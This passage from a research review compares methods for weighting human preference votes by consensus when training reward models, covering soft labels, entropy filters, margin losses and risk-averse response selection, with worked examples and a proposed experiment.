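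where λ sets the overall strength of the discount, and a and b set the influence of each source. A developer could make b small so that the agent avoids actions the model knows little about without avoiding everything that divides people. With equal values, the two sources have the same effect.

Singha tested the method in simulated control tasks and in grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares, some of which are traps with misleading rewards. Three artificial raters supplied noisy scores. On a ten-by-ten grid, the method reduced visits to traps in the last 100 episodes from about 4,290 to 274. The average reward fell from 166 to 1.2, which Singha attributes to avoiding the traps. But reaching the goal was worth 10, so the agent may also have often missed the goal.

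The formula is also a problem for language reward models because adding a constant to every Bradley–Terry score can change the order of the discounted scores, even though it doesn't change the predicted preferences. Suppose A scores 2 with a total discount term of 1, and B scores 1.5 with a term of 0.2. The discounted scores are 1 for A and 1.25 for B. If we subtract 3 from both original scores, the discounted scores become −0.5 and −1.25, which puts A ahead. Anyone using the method with a reward model would first have to choose a meaningful zero for the scores.

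### The four cases again

The table compares these methods on the illustrative cases from the background section. Methods that use several votes are given the true population shares, and every ensemble member gives the stated probability unless otherwise noted.

| Method | Known agreement (95%, model 0.95) | Missed agreement (95%, model 0.50) | Known split (50%, model 0.50) | Missed split (50%, model 0.95) |
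|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 1 − entropy | Weight 0.71 | Weight 0.71 | Weight 0 | Weight 0 |
| Reliability-aware weight | Weight 0.81 | Weight 0.81 | Weight 0.50, or dropped as a tie | Weight 0.50, or dropped as a tie |
| Soft label | No change | Raises the gap to 2.94 | No change | Lowers the gap to 0 |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | Reduces rare votes for B | Full weight for every vote | Full weight for every vote | Reduces or reverses votes for B |
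| *AERO*'s entropy filter | Keeps the item | Drops the item | Drops the item | Keeps the item |
| Two-source discount | Small discount | Larger discount if ensemble members differ | Discount for rater spread | Discount for rater spread |

Only the soft label corrects both kinds of mistake. A weight of 1 minus the entropy lets the model learn from a missed agreement but doesn't correct a missed split, so the model stays wrongly confident. Reliability-weighted DPO may make a missed split worse, because half the votes contradict the model and look like errors. *AERO*'s filter drops the missed agreement, even though the model has the most to learn from it. If the ensemble's members were instead confident in opposite directions, the item would pass the filter and might go to an outside source for a label.

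### What counts as consensus

All methods that weight by agreement depend on the votes reflecting real agreement in the population. Four matching votes are weak evidence of that. If every split of the population between the two responses is equally likely before any votes are seen, it takes 28 matching votes to be 95% sure that no more than a tenth of the population prefers the other response.

The votes must also come from the people whose agreement matters. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians, who split 49% to 48% between keeping ethnic-based privileges and treating everyone equally. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysian respondents supported equal treatment. Four raters drawn only from the Malay group would unanimously support the privileges about 28% of the time, even though young Malaysians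 overall were almost evenly divided.

Consensus should also last over time, and only asking raters the same questions again can show whether it does. Removing inconsistent raters is no substitute, because the choice of raters can matter a lot, as Ghafouri and colleagues showed when they found that 18.6% of harm labels flipped.

Finally, raters who follow the same instructions can agree without sharing a preference. If a rubric requires raters to prefer the shorter response, they may vote 4–0 for it even though half the users want more detail. The rubric is useful for enforcing a rule about length, but the votes then measure how clearly the rule is written. To find out whether users agree with the rule, the developer could ask a separate group to judge some of the same items without the rubric.

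### Objections to weighting by consensus

People disagree on many prompts where a model's behaviour matters most, such as requests it might refuse. Giving these prompts little or no weight doesn't make the model neutral, because it still has to answer similar ones and will fall back on what it did before preference training or on what it learned from less contested items. If raters unanimously prefer detailed answers to factual questions, for example, the model may also give long answers about necklaces, even though people are split on whether they want detail there.

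Huang and colleagues reply that the contested votes would teach the model to be confident about arbitrary winners. That is a good reason not to train on majority labels at full weight, but it doesn't show that a small weight is better than a soft label. Their benchmarks also measure average performance across many prompts, so they can't show whether people on either side of a divisive question were happier with the answers.

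A related objection is that choosing one winner hides other valid answers. Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge three responses to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. Participants could accept as many responses as they liked. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the three responses were acceptable to a majority. For example, Malaysia's independence can reasonably be dated to 1957 or 1963, depending on whether someone means the Federation of Malaya or the later, larger country.

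The 79% is close to what chance alone would produce, given that participants accepted 65% of all the responses they judged. If each response independently had a 65% chance of being accepted in each judgment, about 80% of prompts would have two or more responses with majority support. The 79% therefore can't show that the alternatives reflect distinct cultural views, although some of the participants' written explanations do show this. The result is still evidence that a response can lose a comparison without being unacceptable, so losing is a poor sign of unacceptability. The researchers didn't train a model, so the effect on model behaviour is unknown.

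**Keeping contested items in training.** One way to avoid silencing contested prompts is to change how large a score gap a reward model needs. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, subtract a margin m from the gap inside the loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

With four votes, m would be 1 for 4–0, 0.5 for 3–1 and 0 for 2–2. Unanimous items therefore train the model toward a larger gap, while contested items keep their ordinary influence. But the loss for a contested item keeps falling as the gap grows, so the model can still become overconfident about a divided vote.

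Padmakumar and colleagues calculated the margins from ten votes by a language model on each training item. They asked three people to estimate how ten others would vote on 150 test items. For prompts with several good answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. It barely changed for prompts with one correct answer. The evidence is thin because the first group had 106 prompts and the second had 44, and it relies on people's guesses about how others would vote. The researchers also warn that following the majority can fail to represent minority views.

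**Using disagreement when choosing a response.** Another reply is to leave the training data alone. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, generate several responses and choose the one with the highest

−(1/β) log(average of e^(−β × rating))

Here β controls how heavily low ratings count and is unrelated to the β in DPO. Suppose four people would rate one response 5, 5, 5 and 1, and another 4, 4, 4 and 3. The first has the higher average, 4 against 3.75, but with β at 1 it scores 2.3 and the second scores 3.6, so the method chooses the second. Unlike Singha's discount, this rule makes the same choice if a constant is added to every rating.

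On prompts with high disagreement, people scored the responses chosen this way higher than the baseline's, and their scores varied less. At scale, however, the method replaces human ratings with a reward model's scores for slightly altered inputs. Evidence from other kinds of model uncertainty suggests checking such a proxy carefully. The rule also favours responses that nobody dislikes, which may be sensible when everyone sees the same answer, but it can mean that a minority never gets the answer it likes best.

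Responding differently to different users would avoid some of these compromises, and Padmakumar and colleagues mention it as a promising alternative. It wouldn't help with decisions that apply to everyone, such as which requests a model should refuse. For those, *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats combining raters' answers as a voting problem, in which someone has to choose a rule and justify it.

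### Claims that training has and hasn't tested

| Claim | Evidence from training |
|---|---|
| Estimating raters' reliability improves general performance | Tested with human votes on two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters |
| Weighting by agreement adds to that improvement | Small gain in one comparison with a language model |
| Weights inferred from a model protect against wrong labels | Tested on language models with artificially reversed labels |
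| Entropy filtering removes prompts that divide people | Not tested, because the labels came from a reward model |
| Separate discounts for raters and models make language models safer | Tested only in simulated worlds with artificial raters |
| Weighting by consensus serves users better on contested prompts | Not tested |

None of these studies compares all four ways of handling a contested item using the same human votes. MultiPref has enough votes per item for a first attempt. Researchers could train a separate copy of one language model on each of majority labels at full weight, majority labels with smaller weights, soft labels and separate votes, plus a copy trained without the contested items. They should keep the average weight the same in every version, so that the effect of a lower total weight isn't mistaken for an effect of the weighting method, and repeat each run several times.

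The test should use new prompts on which at least 20 people from the target population have judged each pair of responses. New raters could score each model's answers, and the researchers could report both the average score and how many people found an answer unacceptable. A model that pleases 70% of people can have the same average as one that mildly satisfies everybody, but a developer may have good reasons to prefer one.
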